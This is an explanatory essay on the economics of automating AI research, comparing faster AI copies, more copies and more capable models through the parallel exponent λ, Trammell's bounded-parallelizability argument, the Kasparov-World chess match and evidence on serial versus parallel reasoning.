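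A fast machine with enough memory can therefore do the work of one hundred slow ones, but the slow machines can't match its speed on work that has to happen in sequence. Operators still have to choose between speed and copies, because a copy that gets a hundredth of the machine's time is no longer fast. The objection is also a stronger argument for one hundred different people than for one hundred copies, which all begin with the same blind spots.

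### Turning hardware into speed

A laboratory may be unable to run one copy a hundred times faster. On the hardware that Erdil modelled, using one hundred times as many chips made one copy at most ten times faster. With equal hardware, the comparison is therefore between one hundred copies and a single copy running at perhaps ten times the speed.

Software improvements may also increase the number of copies more than their speed. Redwood Research guesses that a million-fold increase in effective compute would make each copy four times faster and allow a thousand times as many copies, with the rest of the gain going into better minds. Davidson and Houlden apply this guess to a workforce of 30,000 AI researchers at 30 times human speed, which would become 30 million at 120 times human speed. At λ = 0.4, the extra copies would multiply the rate of progress by about 16 and the extra speed by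 only 4. Copies can contribute more to progress than speed because they are much easier to add, even when a doubling of speed is worth far more than a doubling of copies.

By 2013, Yudkowsky no longer thought hardware speed was likely to be a key factor in rapid AI progress, though at seventeen he used to ask what would happen to the pace of computing once computers were doing the research. He pointed out that chips had become little faster at serial work since 2004. He thought it more likely that the first AI systems would take many more sequential steps per thought than they needed. Better algorithms could remove the unnecessary steps and make the mind faster on the same chips.

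Speed may be worth a high price where a laboratory can buy it. *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, a forecast by Jacob Steinhardt, estimates that a language model in 2030 will work five times as fast as a person, and that paying five times as much for each operation could raise this to 125 times. On a fixed budget, a laboratory that paid for the faster setting could run only one copy for every 125 slower ones, each working 25 times faster, so it would do a fifth as much thinking in total. If λ were 0.4 and its experiments kept up, it would still make about 3.6 times as much progress. If λ were above two-thirds, it would do better with the slower copies.

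## The case that research can use only so many copies

A laboratory choosing between speed and copies needs to know the parallel exponent λ. A general reason to expect λ to be below 1 is that discoveries are what economists call nonrival goods. Any number of people can use a discovery at the same time, so nobody needs a second copy of it. A bakery that opens an identical second branch can sell twice as many cakes, but a chemist who discovers a battery material that another chemist has already published adds almost nothing except some confidence that the first result was right.

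Trammell argues from this difference that research can use only so many workers. A company that doubles its staff, machines and land can at least double its goods, because it can do the same thing twice. Repeating the same research is mostly worthless, so extra researchers speed up progress only if someone can split the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

The argument applies to how fast a field progresses. It does not apply to the number of tasks finished, because one hundred copies can translate one hundred different manuals without interfering with one another.

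Researchers can duplicate work even when they all choose sensibly. Suppose battery chemists agree that one approach has a 30% chance of working and another has a 25% chance. Two rival firms that can each make only one attempt will both pick the better approach. If it fails, it fails for both, so the chance of a working battery is 30%. If each firm tried a different approach, the chance would be about 48%. Arora, Hasan and Miles (2025), in *If You Had One Shot*, study this kind of crowding among firms that get only a single try. A laboratory that owns one hundred copies can assign a different approach to each, as long as the copies can think of one hundred approaches.

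### The growth equation

The standard equation for research, which many AI forecasters also use, is:

rate of progress = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the quality of an AI company's software. The rate of progress is the percentage by which A grows in a year. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that fits the equation to the field. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. The exponent β measures how much harder further progress becomes as the technology improves. If β is 0.5, the same number of researchers makes progress half as fast once the technology is four times as good.

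A small change in λ makes a large difference when the number of researchers rises a hundredfold:

| λ | Progress with 100 times the researchers | Researchers needed to double progress | Researchers needed for 100 times the progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 32 times | 2.5 times as many | 460 times as many |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 4 times as many | 10,000 times as many |
| 0.2 | 2.5 times | 32 times as many | 10 billion times as many |

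People often confuse λ with β, because both make a field's progress look disappointing for the number of people in it. If one hundred pickers enter an orchard where one used to work alone, they will pick fewer than one hundred times as many apples on the first morning, because they reach for the same apples and wait for the same ladders. This is the immediate effect of a low λ. By the end of the week, only the apples at the tops of the trees remain, and each takes longer to reach. This is the effect of β, which the single picker would also have faced, but much later.

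In a field that improves its technology by 5% a year, with λ and β both at 0.5, one hundred times as many researchers would immediately raise the rate to 50% a year. The rate would then fall as they used up the easier discoveries. After 36 years it would be back at 5%, but the technology would be one hundred times as good as at the start. The original staff would have made it only 3.6 times as good in that time.

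Copying a workforce once therefore gives a long but temporary burst of progress. To keep up the rate of progress, a field needs more and more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that an AI company could add them by improving its software so that each copy needs less computing power. The company could then run more copies on the same chips, much as population growth adds human researchers. Without such improvements, the number of copies stays fixed, and in models of this kind a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth.

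### Why the historical record leaves λ open

In the economist Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, the growth rate was proportional to the amount of research, which corresponds to a λ of 1 and a β of 0. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that this did not fit the facts. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a forum post by Trammell, recounts that the population had grown greatly over the century and the share of people doing research had grown even faster, but economic growth had not sped up. Either researchers were getting in one another's way, or ideas were becoming harder to find, or both.

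Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years (quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*). The country therefore has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. They also estimate, as Genewein and colleagues report, that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

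The title of that paper suggests that β is the cause, but the chip figures fit almost any λ. If λ is 1, the 18 times as many researchers do 18 times the useful work, and since progress has kept the same pace, improvements must be 18 times harder to find. If λ is 0.5, they do 4.2 times the useful work, and improvements are 4.2 times harder to find. At a λ of 0.2, both figures are 1.8. The value of λ would matter, though, if copies made the chip industry's research staff 100 times larger tomorrow. Progress would then be 100 times as fast at a λ of 1, 10 times as fast at 0.5, and 2.5 times as fast at 0.2.

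To tell these possibilities apart, an economist needs a field where the number of researchers changed suddenly. A hiring spree doesn't change the technology overnight, so any immediate change in the pace of work is due to λ rather than β. Such cases are rare, because new researchers take years to train and their results arrive late. When staff and technology both grow smoothly for decades, economists can estimate the ratio of λ to β much better than either number alone.

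Estimates also depend on how people count researchers. Bloom and his co-authors use an "effective number of researchers", which, as the OECD explains, is total spending on research and development divided by a scientist's wage. Because part of that spending pays for equipment and materials, a field that buys bigger microscopes appears to have hired more scientists. An exponent based on this measure describes what happens when staff and equipment grow together, so a company that adds only copies should expect a smaller gain in output.

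For AI research itself, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who counted the different people publishing papers in a subfield. Their estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β across three subfields. A λ of 1.4 would mean that one hundred times as many researchers make about 630 times the progress, so each researcher becomes more productive as others join. That could happen in a young field where people build shared tools and datasets. But AI researchers also had rapidly growing amounts of computing power in those years, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains attributed to research may have come from hardware. A count of authors also misses people in neighbouring fields whose work contributed. Even the ratio of λ to β is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from about 0.4 to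 2.7 in one of the three subfields.

### The value Forethought uses

In Forethought's model of an intelligence explosion, Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6. They justify a value below 1 with the old remark that nine women can't make a baby in a month. They cite Neves and Sequeira's statistical review of published estimates but do not derive 0.6 from it, and they say they know of no good evidence on what the value should be.

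They then halve the exponent to 0.3 to allow for experiments, and their simulations use a range from 0.15 to 0.6 for this halved figure. Under these assumptions, a hundred times as many copies would multiply the rate of progress by about 4, with a range from 2 to 16.

The choice also affects whether, and how much, progress would accelerate. Once AI does all of a company's AI research, better software lets the company run more copies, which then improve the software further. Each doubling of software quality comes sooner than the last if λ is larger than β after any reduction for experiments, and the larger the difference, the sooner it comes. With the averages that Chan and colleagues use, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. With Davidson and Houlden's middle values, which put β at 0.25, each takes 97% as long.

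At 76%, progress becomes ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings, which Chan and colleagues estimate would take a year and a half. At 97%, it would take 66 doublings. Davidson and Houlden guess that software can improve by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion before it reaches its limits, and even the upper figure is only 53 doublings. Progress accelerates under both sets of numbers, but in Davidson and Houlden's forecast much of the extra speed has to come from the initial jump, when the company first replaces its researchers with far more numerous and faster copies.

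### Are copies like additional people?

All of these exponents, measured or guessed, are based on human research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how they are used in a forecast about AI. It combines human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments into a single quantity called research effort, and assumes that progress depends only on this quantity. This assumption lets forecasters use data on human research to predict what AI researchers will do.

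Copies might well do better than the human figures suggest. A field that grows a hundredfold has to recruit people who would not have got a job in it before, and some of them contribute little. This decline in average ability may explain part of the apparently low λ, and it would not happen with copies, because the hundredth is as able as the first. Human researchers also work for competing organisations that keep secrets, so two companies can spend years on the same dead end without knowing it. Copies in one laboratory could read a list of everything the others have tried.

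On the other hand, copies that start from the same learned state lack the different educations and hunches that people bring to a field. Human data therefore can't even show whether λ is higher or lower for copies than for people.

### A trillion engineers in ten minutes

Trammell objects to any constant λ, whatever its value, because the growth equation then allows progress to be as fast as one likes, given enough researchers.

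His example of the robot factory, where no number of today's engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, shows what is wrong with this. Suppose one hundred engineers would normally need two years to double the factory's productivity. Ten minutes is about 105,000 times shorter. With λ at 0.5, the equation implies that 105,000² times as many engineers, or about a trillion in all, could do the job in that time, but in reality they would still have to wait for their tests.

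Lowering λ does not solve the problem. It only raises the number of engineers in the absurd prediction.

Trammell does not think the factory's limit is permanent. An accurate enough simulation of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once, and better robots might one day rebuild the whole factory quickly. He calls the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results "parallelization technology". Software that lets thousands of programmers change the same program without overwriting one another's work would be an everyday example, and he mentions teams of AI agents as a recent one.

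In Trammell's model, the useful amount of research effort is the amount available or the amount that current parallelization technology can handle, whichever is smaller. If a field's tools can keep 10,000 researchers usefully busy, going from 1,000 to 10,000 speeds up progress in the ordinary way, but going from 10,000 to a million adds nothing until the tools improve. Trammell thinks the supply of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past, which would explain why economists could ignore the limit on parallelization. According to *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, he and Anton Korinek relied almost exclusively on the standard approach, which ignores that limit, for the automation of research in their review of the literature on AI and growth.

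The change from ordinary growth to a hard ceiling could also be gradual. Managers tend to hand out the easily separated tasks first, so each further increase in staff goes into work that is harder to divide. In one hypothetical field, λ is 0.9 for the first tenfold increase in researchers, 0.6 for the next and 0.3 for the one after that. The first two increases together multiply progress by 32, and somebody who measured them would conclude that λ is 0.75. They would then expect a thousand times the original staff to make 178 times the progress, when the actual figure would be 63.

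### Can a laboratory try everything at once?

Trammell argues that even in AI research, where much of the work consists of trying things on a computer, no company could get enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. A model with 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) could take 2 to the power of 10 trillion forms, even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1. By Trammell's calculation, storing all these models with today's technology would take a structure far wider than the distance light could have travelled since the universe began.

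Researchers have to choose what to try, and good choices depend on earlier results. Trying many approaches in parallel works well when they are independent and each takes few resources. If one hundred such approaches each have a 2% chance of success, trying them all gives an 87% chance that at least one works. But if the approaches worth trying next year depend on what works this year, a laboratory can't start on them now, however many copies it has. Training runs and other experiments also involve long sequences of calculations that must be done in order, and adding chips does not shorten them much.

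### How fast the ceiling rises

Whether the ceiling matters after AI takes over research depends on how fast parallelization technology improves, and Trammell distinguishes three cases. If it improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the ceiling never limits progress and the standard forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology the researchers are working on, progress still explodes but takes longer to do so. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising. A company might go from doubling the quality of its software every year to doubling it every three months, then stay at three months even as its chips become able to run ten times as many copies.

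This weakens the usual historical argument for an intelligence explosion, which is that AI software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If software had improved more slowly than research effort grew, Trammell's model would also rule out an explosion on a fixed stock of hardware. By several estimates it improved faster, so an explosion is possible but not certain in his model. Its timing depends on a number that hardly anyone has tried to measure.

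He does expect a one-time jump in the ceiling when AI systems replace human researchers. Copies start with the same knowledge and can share their code and experiment logs, so they may be much easier to coordinate than people. Davidson and Houlden add that copies might exchange their internal states directly instead of putting everything into words. They guess that such improvements in coordination could be worth a factor of three to ten.

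The jump may need to be much larger than that. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, the hardware could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. If a company could usefully employ only 4,000 today, the ceiling would have to rise 500-fold before even the low estimate of two million AI researchers could all contribute. But today's ceiling may already be well above 4,000, especially if Trammell is right that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit.

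The forecasters he criticises have partly accepted his argument. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, cite the underlying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, and agree that the standard models may fail for extremely large amounts of research labour. Economists have checked these models only against growth of a few percent a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that human research effort worldwide is growing by less than 5% a year and that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Nobody has observed how λ changes under such conditions.

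Genewein and colleagues reply to a more pessimistic view than Trammell's. They consider it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of AI researchers would have a negligible effect on research. Trammell expects automated research to produce a technological explosion and greatly speed up innovation in many fields. A ceiling limits what the last million copies add, but the first few thousand could still be extremely valuable.

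### Measuring λ with agents

AI agents allow an experiment that economists could never run on people. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The results would show at what group size the extra agents mostly repeat one another's work or spend their time coordinating. Researchers could then improve the agents' tools and see whether that size increases.

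He stresses that the design has to separate the effect of working in parallel from the effect of ideas becoming harder to find. This is not easy with a fixed time limit, because one hundred agents get further than a single agent and so reach the harder improvements sooner. Their total progress then makes λ look lower than it is. Measuring how long each group takes to reach the same target would avoid the problem, because every group would then face improvements of the same difficulty. If one agent needed 100 hours and one hundred agents needed 10, λ would be 0.5 over that range.

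*The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* suggests another test, using the recorded improvements to NanoGPT's training. If one change cuts training time by 20%, a second also cuts it by 20%, and the two together cut it by 36%, the changes don't depend on each other, and two people could have found them in the same week. If the second change helps only after somebody has made the first, extra researchers working on the original version would not have noticed that it was useful, however many there were. A researcher could check this by applying the improvements in different orders, which takes little compute on a model this small. The result would not show whether research on the largest models, where a training run can take three months, can be divided among researchers as easily.

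## The case that better minds count for more than numbers

Even if λ were 1, one hundred copies of a researcher could only do more of what that researcher can already do. If a mathematician has a 1% chance of proving a theorem in a year, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred copies of her, working independently, will prove it. If her chance is one in a million, the copies' chance is about one in ten thousand. If the proof needs an idea she could never have, the copies have no chance, but a better mathematician might find the proof alone.

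This argument applies to hard problems and to the rate of progress in fields that depend on solving them. It doesn't apply to the number of ordinary tasks completed, since a hundred competent translators will get through more manuals than one brilliant translator.

AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, illustrates Bostrom's idea of quality superintelligence with general relativity. It suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together to invent the theory would probably fail where Einstein succeeded. If they instead worked independently, they would probably fail only if each had less than about a one in 14,000 chance of success. Nobody can measure a chance that small, so the example rests on a judgement about how discovery works.

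### Chimpanzees and von Neumann

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* considers a more extreme case, in which chimpanzees can pass skills directly from one brain to another, so that their knowledge accumulates as human knowledge does. One side of a dialogue in the paper argues that they would probably still never understand linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, even in a million years. If so, no number of chimpanzees could match one mathematician at this kind of work.

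Yudkowsky also compares the mathematician John von Neumann, whom many consider the cleverest person who ever lived, with other people. Von Neumann's scientific output was far more than twice the average, though his brain does not seem to have been even twice the average size. Counting people by the compute in their heads would therefore count him as roughly one person.

Chess programs show the same problem with counting compute. Deep Rybka 3 plays far better than Garry Kasparov did, using 2.8 billion operations a second. That is about three millionths of a human brain's compute, by the smaller of the two estimates used earlier (10¹⁵ operations a second). Rybka can only play chess, but its advantage comes from using its compute well.

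These comparisons show that ability can differ enormously between minds with similar hardware, but not how many average mathematicians it would have taken to match von Neumann. The gap between two AI models released a year apart may also be more like the gap between two colleagues than between two species.

If any human-level mind could think about anything thinkable, as in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a better mind would only reach the same ideas sooner. Yudkowsky doubts this because some people seem unable to learn linear algebra at all. With endless time and paper, such a person could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand, one operation at a time, and still not understand the subject.

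The simulation would still produce von Neumann's theorems eventually, but too late for most purposes. If, as before, each second of his thought takes 10¹⁵ operations, simulating the first second at one operation a second would take about 32 million years.

### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Microsoft hosted an online chess game between Kasparov, then the world's highest-ranked player, and a team open to anyone, which chose its moves by vote. More than 50,000 people took part at least once. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

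*The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) describes how the crowd chose its moves. Four players aged 14 to 19 served as coaches, and each recommended a move. About 5,000 people then voted, and the most popular move was played. At least nine in ten voters saw only the coaches' recommendations. The others met on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular and respected analysts. Marko coordinated the board as a volunteer, so the account comes partly from the losing side.

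Irina Krush, the 15-year-old coach who worked most closely with the discussion board, combined its analysis with her own. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, sometimes by less than one percentage point. The move she recommended on the 10th turn had not appeared in any recorded game, and it surprised Kasparov.

After 50 moves the game was still a theoretical draw. In *The Kasparov-World Queen Endgame*, Regan agrees with Kasparov that Black had little margin for error from the next move on. Krush then lost a vote for the first time in 40 moves, and some people claimed to have stuffed the ballot box. Microsoft replied that this was impossible, but a member of the team soon showed that one person could supply 5% of the votes.

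However, the position was still a draw until move 54, when the voters made the losing mistake by choosing a pawn move that Krush and the board had recommended. Another coach, Etienne Bacrot, had proposed a queen move that would have held the draw. Four moves later, an e-mail from Krush arrived late and the voters picked a move that the board knew would lose quickly. According to Marko and Haworth, Kasparov's win after move 54 could otherwise have taken another 83 moves, and his own analysis immediately after the game did not find the win.

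Yudkowsky compares the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, on each side. Kasparov had about 10¹⁴ and the five thousand voters had very roughly 10¹⁸, but Kasparov won. Yudkowsky also believes the World Team played at a far higher level than its best individual members, so numbers and organisation did help. He attributes part of the defeat to the limits of speech, because a player who had analysed a position in depth could not copy that state of mind into a hundred others and have each explore a different continuation.

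The synapse count overstates the crowd's strength. Most voters were not strong players and probably gave each move a few minutes, so the World Team did far less than 5,000 times as much thinking as Kasparov. Much of its serious analysis came from a small group. Kasparov sometimes consulted other grandmasters. He also read the World Team's forum, while the team could not see his plans. Yudkowsky admits in a footnote that this weakens the evidence substantially.

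Crowds are also at a greater disadvantage in chess than they would be in research. The World Team had to agree on one move, so Bacrot's good idea was useless once it lost the vote, whereas a laboratory can try several ideas at once.

If the voters had moved the queen on move 54, people might now cite the same game as evidence that a well-organised crowd can hold the world's best player to a draw. A better test of the value of copies would be Kasparov against one hundred copies of a slightly weaker grandmaster, who would all have the same strengths and make the same mistakes.

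### Converting ability into headcount

To compare better minds with more minds, a forecaster needs to estimate how many average researchers one better researcher is worth. Tom Davidson, whose model with Houlden supplied several of the exponents in earlier sections, builds this estimate from small steps instead of comparing average researchers directly with a genius. He asks how many average researchers would make progress as fast as someone slightly better, then assumes that the next step up is worth the same again.

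In his illustration, raising researchers' productivity by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much people differ, makes progress 1.5 times as fast, as does tripling their number. Two such increases in productivity make progress 2.25 times as fast, which in the model is equivalent to nine times the headcount. Six make it about 11 times as fast, equivalent to 729 times the headcount.

Davidson accepts that perhaps no number of average people could match the researcher at the top of this chain. His method also assumes that λ stays at about 0.37 however large the headcount becomes, the kind of assumption that Trammell attacks. Davidson argues that most of the 729 researchers are fictional and stand for ability, so the answer can still be right if each further step in ability makes progress 1.5 times as fast. He hopes that his two unrealistic assumptions, that ability is equivalent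 to copies and that copies never stop being useful, roughly cancel out.

In the model itself, he assumes that training AI researchers with ten times as much effective compute makes them progress four times as fast. When he checked this against a survey of researchers at AI laboratories, he got a speedup of only 2.2 times. Doubling the training compute would then make progress about 1.3 times as fast, instead of 1.5 times. Combined with his other assumptions, the lower figure implied that a company would do better to double its number of copies than to double its training compute, which seemed wrong to him. He calls the value of better researchers a big source of uncertainty in the model.

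The survey's respondents also estimated that a laboratory staffed entirely by top researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed entirely by median researchers. To keep up, the median laboratory would need 21 times as many people at a λ of 0.6, 98 times as many at 0.4, and 450 times as many at 0.3. At 0.4, then, one hundred copies of a median researcher would roughly match one top researcher. These figures come from guesses about imaginary laboratories, and they cover only the range of ability found among people.

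A reader of Davidson's forecast doubted that anyone could extend such figures beyond that range. A few months into an intelligence explosion, the best AI researchers might make advances each month that no number of humans could make in a month. The reader imagined a person able to memorise and understand the whole internet, who might easily find many ideas that are nearly impossible for everyone else to see. In the orchard from the previous section, a much taller picker can reach fruit that no number of shorter pickers could, so the shorter pickers' falling harvest would be a poor guide to how much the taller one could pick at first.

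Davidson agreed that better minds would probably account for most of the progress in that period, partly because a company would already have so many copies that more would add little. To investigate the objection, he proposed a survey comparing the very best researcher with the tenth best. The existing survey compared the top with the median. If unusual ability opens up ideas that nobody else can reach, its value should rise steeply near the top of the human range. He expected the new survey to increase his estimate.

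### If only copies or only abilities improve

The standard growth equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI calls this implausible and proposes a different model.

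Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and people do the rest. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of compute can do on AI's share, so higher efficiency is like having more copies. Extra work on one task only partly makes up for too little work on another. The elasticity of substitution measures how far it can, and zero would mean that it can't at all. Tadepalli's main estimate is 0.61.

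Suppose a company keeps its human staff and adds AI researchers. With that elasticity, his equations give the following research capacity, as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone:

| Share of tasks AI can do | 1 AI researcher per person | 100 per person | Unlimited AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 2 | 68 | 367 |
| 99% | 2 | 101 | 134,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, even unlimited copies raise capacity less than sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. With only one AI researcher per person, new abilities stop helping once capacity has doubled, because the same AI workforce is spread over more tasks. One hundred copies per person add close to one hundred people's worth of capacity only when AI can do nearly everything.

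Tadepalli uses the model to ask whether progress could keep accelerating without more hardware or more people. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still perform hold back the rest. If only capability improves, the AI workforce stops growing while ideas become harder to find, and progress slows.

For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of cumulative research has to more than double both AI's efficiency and the ceiling on capacity set by the tasks that only people can do. Using recent data, Tadepalli estimates that a doubling makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, just above that threshold, while gains in capability raise the ceiling 11-fold, far above it.

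Tadepalli then repeated the calculation with 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, and only the efficiency condition in 7%. The efficiency condition was the weaker of the two in 80% of combinations. He cautions that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose for noisy data.

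This result is awkward for the view that only better minds matter. If AI is already learning to do new research tasks this quickly, a shortage of cheap copies is more likely to hold it back. But the result depends partly on how Tadepalli defines efficiency. An AI that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient, so enough students can still replace Radford on any single task. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and the possibility that AI with better research judgement than any human drives an explosion.

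### Knowledge that nobody has alone

Better brains may be only part of the reason humans landed on the Moon and chimpanzees did not. There are also far more humans, and they can pass on what they learn through speech and writing. The more of the Moon landing one attributes to these advantages, the less one can attribute to individual intelligence. Yudkowsky sets out this argument at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, but he doesn't accept its conclusion that minds better than ours would gain little.

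AISafety.info points out that numbers and organisation let a company design every part of a smartphone, which no one person could do, as long as the work divides into pieces that individuals can manage. Even von Neumann could not have designed a computer if he had been born before writing was invented.

Some of the benefits of sharing knowledge may come only once. Yudkowsky compares a population that can't pass on anything it learns with one that can pass on 1%. One thousand members of the second might outperform one hundred million of the first. It doesn't follow that one thousand who shared everything would outperform one hundred million who shared 1%. Once minds can learn from one another at all, numbers might matter more than further improvements in sharing.

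He replies that the gains from the printing press seem to have exceeded those from speech or writing, even though it only made an existing kind of sharing cheaper. People may also be barely past the point at which sharing becomes useful, and copies that could exchange complete skills would be much further past it. This argument is a good reason to expect a lot from well-connected copies, but a weaker reason to expect a lot from a single better mind, because the gains it describes come from communication.

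The two explanations are compatible, since knowledge accumulates only among minds that can understand it. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so a new copy starts with much of what people have recorded. But a hundred more copies add nothing to that knowledge until they discover something themselves.

### Filling every post with the ablest

As a laboratory hires more people, the average ability of its staff tends to fall. Copying a scientist avoids this. It also avoids having to educate each new scientist separately, which Yudkowsky counts as duplicated labour compared with "Xeroxing another copy of Einstein". Similarly, if the members of the World Team had been AIs, they could have copied the chess skill of their best player into the others.

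Copying can even raise average ability, if the ablest researcher fills every post. According to the survey that Davidson used, a leading AI company would progress 2.5 times as fast if top researchers filled all its existing posts. If it then employed a hundred copies for every post, progress would be another 6.3 times as fast with a λ of 0.4, or about 16 times as fast overall. The extra copies contribute more than the extra ability here, but the company starts with good researchers and increases their number a hundredfold.

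More copies of the most capable mind could still add little. Yudkowsky describes a scenario he doesn't find likely, in which millions of von Neumanns accomplish only logarithmically more than one. Each doubling would then add the same amount of work, and going from one to a million takes only about 20 doublings. A new von Neumann might also achieve less than the original, who lived when easier discoveries were still available.

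The more copies of a mind there are, the more worthwhile it is to improve that mind. Yudkowsky gives the example of an innovation that costs a million dollars and makes everything a company does 1% better. It is a terrible investment for a company worth ten million dollars and a great one for a company worth a billion. An AI laboratory likewise pays once to train a better model, and every copy it runs benefits. A laboratory with hardware for ten copies might do best to buy more hardware, while one that already runs a million has much more to gain from a better model.

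## Evidence on which work must be done in sequence

If a problem is one long chain of dependent steps, extra copies of even the best model can't solve it much faster. Computer scientists have a theory about which problems are like this. Since 2025, several groups have tested language models by giving them the same amount of thinking either as one long chain or as many short ones. Most of this evidence is about solving single hard problems, so it applies to a field's rate of progress only if the field's problems are similar.

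### Inherently serial problems

In an easy sudoku, a solver can fill in many blanks independently, so several people could share the work, but in a hard one each blank depends on the others. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues point out in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) that many easy puzzles may take as much total calculation as one hard puzzle, but extra workers speed up only the easy ones.

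Liu and colleagues' formal definition depends on how the number of rounds of work grows with the size of a problem. Suppose a large enough group has to add up a thousand numbers, and each member can do one addition per round. They can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing after 10 rounds. A single person would need 999. For a million numbers, the group would need 20 rounds. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if the rounds grow about this slowly (no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the problem's size) and the number of workers grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. They call every other problem inherently serial.

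Liu and colleagues give the example of Rule 110, a row of black and white cells that changes in steps. Eight fixed rules determine each cell's next colour based only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Nobody knows a general way to find a cell's colour a thousand steps later without working through the steps in between. Liu and colleagues propose that the same is true of predicting the movements and collisions of many particles, making long series of decisions, and answering mathematical questions.

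Liu and colleagues prove only part of this. All of it rests on the assumption that some problems a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps are inherently serial. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. If it is true, older theorems show that Rule 110 is inherently serial. Liu and colleagues add a theorem about diffusion models, which produce an image or a text by removing noise over many passes. Under certain conditions, such a model can't solve inherently serial problems however many passes it makes. They also construct decision problems in which any nearly optimal strategy is inherently serial.

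For mathematical questions, they argue only from resemblance. A school maths problem can look like a network of sums in which each sum needs the results of earlier ones, and working out such networks is, in general, inherently serial. They don't show that research in any field has this form. They also caution that a problem can be serial in the worst case while most cases in practice have shortcuts, and that an approximate answer may need far fewer steps.

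Even on an inherently serial problem, one hundred workers can be much faster than one. Finding one Rule 110 cell after a thousand steps can take up to a million cell updates, but workers can update all the cells in a row at the same time. One hundred workers would need 10,500 rounds and finish about 95 times sooner than one. About 2,000 workers would reach this method's minimum of 1,000 rounds, and any more would have nothing to do. The theory implies that some problems have such a limit, but a laboratory can't use it to determine whether its hundredth copy is above or below that limit.

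A language model can also do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it writes the next token, because each forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers. Writing out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, allows more steps because each token can build on the earlier ones. Ten short chains contain as many tokens as one chain ten times as long, but the long chain allows ten times as many steps in sequence as each short one.

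### One long chain or many short ones

Suppose two long strings are tangled together, and a solver holding one end must say which of two other ends belongs to the same string. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of this puzzle with networks of numbered points. It proves that if each string has 100 links, a solver who can check 99 points will always find the answer, while one who can check at most 49 has exactly a 50% chance. When language models attempted the puzzle, a vote among many chains of reasoning did not help until each chain was long enough.

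Another experiment used small models trained on a harder version of the puzzle, with junctions. A model that had learned to write down only the shortest path had to guess which branch to take at each junction. With five stages, its chance of guessing right throughout was 1 in 768. It would need about 2,300 independent attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, and each further stage would multiply that number by four. A model that had learned to explore and back out of dead ends wrote longer chains of reasoning and solved the puzzles in a single attempt.

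This task isn't inherently serial, however, by Liu and colleagues' definition. Workers who shared their results could join neighbouring pieces of string, then join the joined pieces, and finish in a few rounds. The short chains fail because they run separately and only their final answers are compared. One hundred copies that talked to one another might do much better.

Several groups have made the same comparison on questions that people might ask. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, tested five open models on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model made three, six or nine attempts of up to 4,096 tokens. The models either made the attempts independently and took a majority vote among the answers, or revised the earlier attempts in each new one. Revision did better than voting in 43 of 45 comparisons,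 with a median lead of about 11 percentage points.

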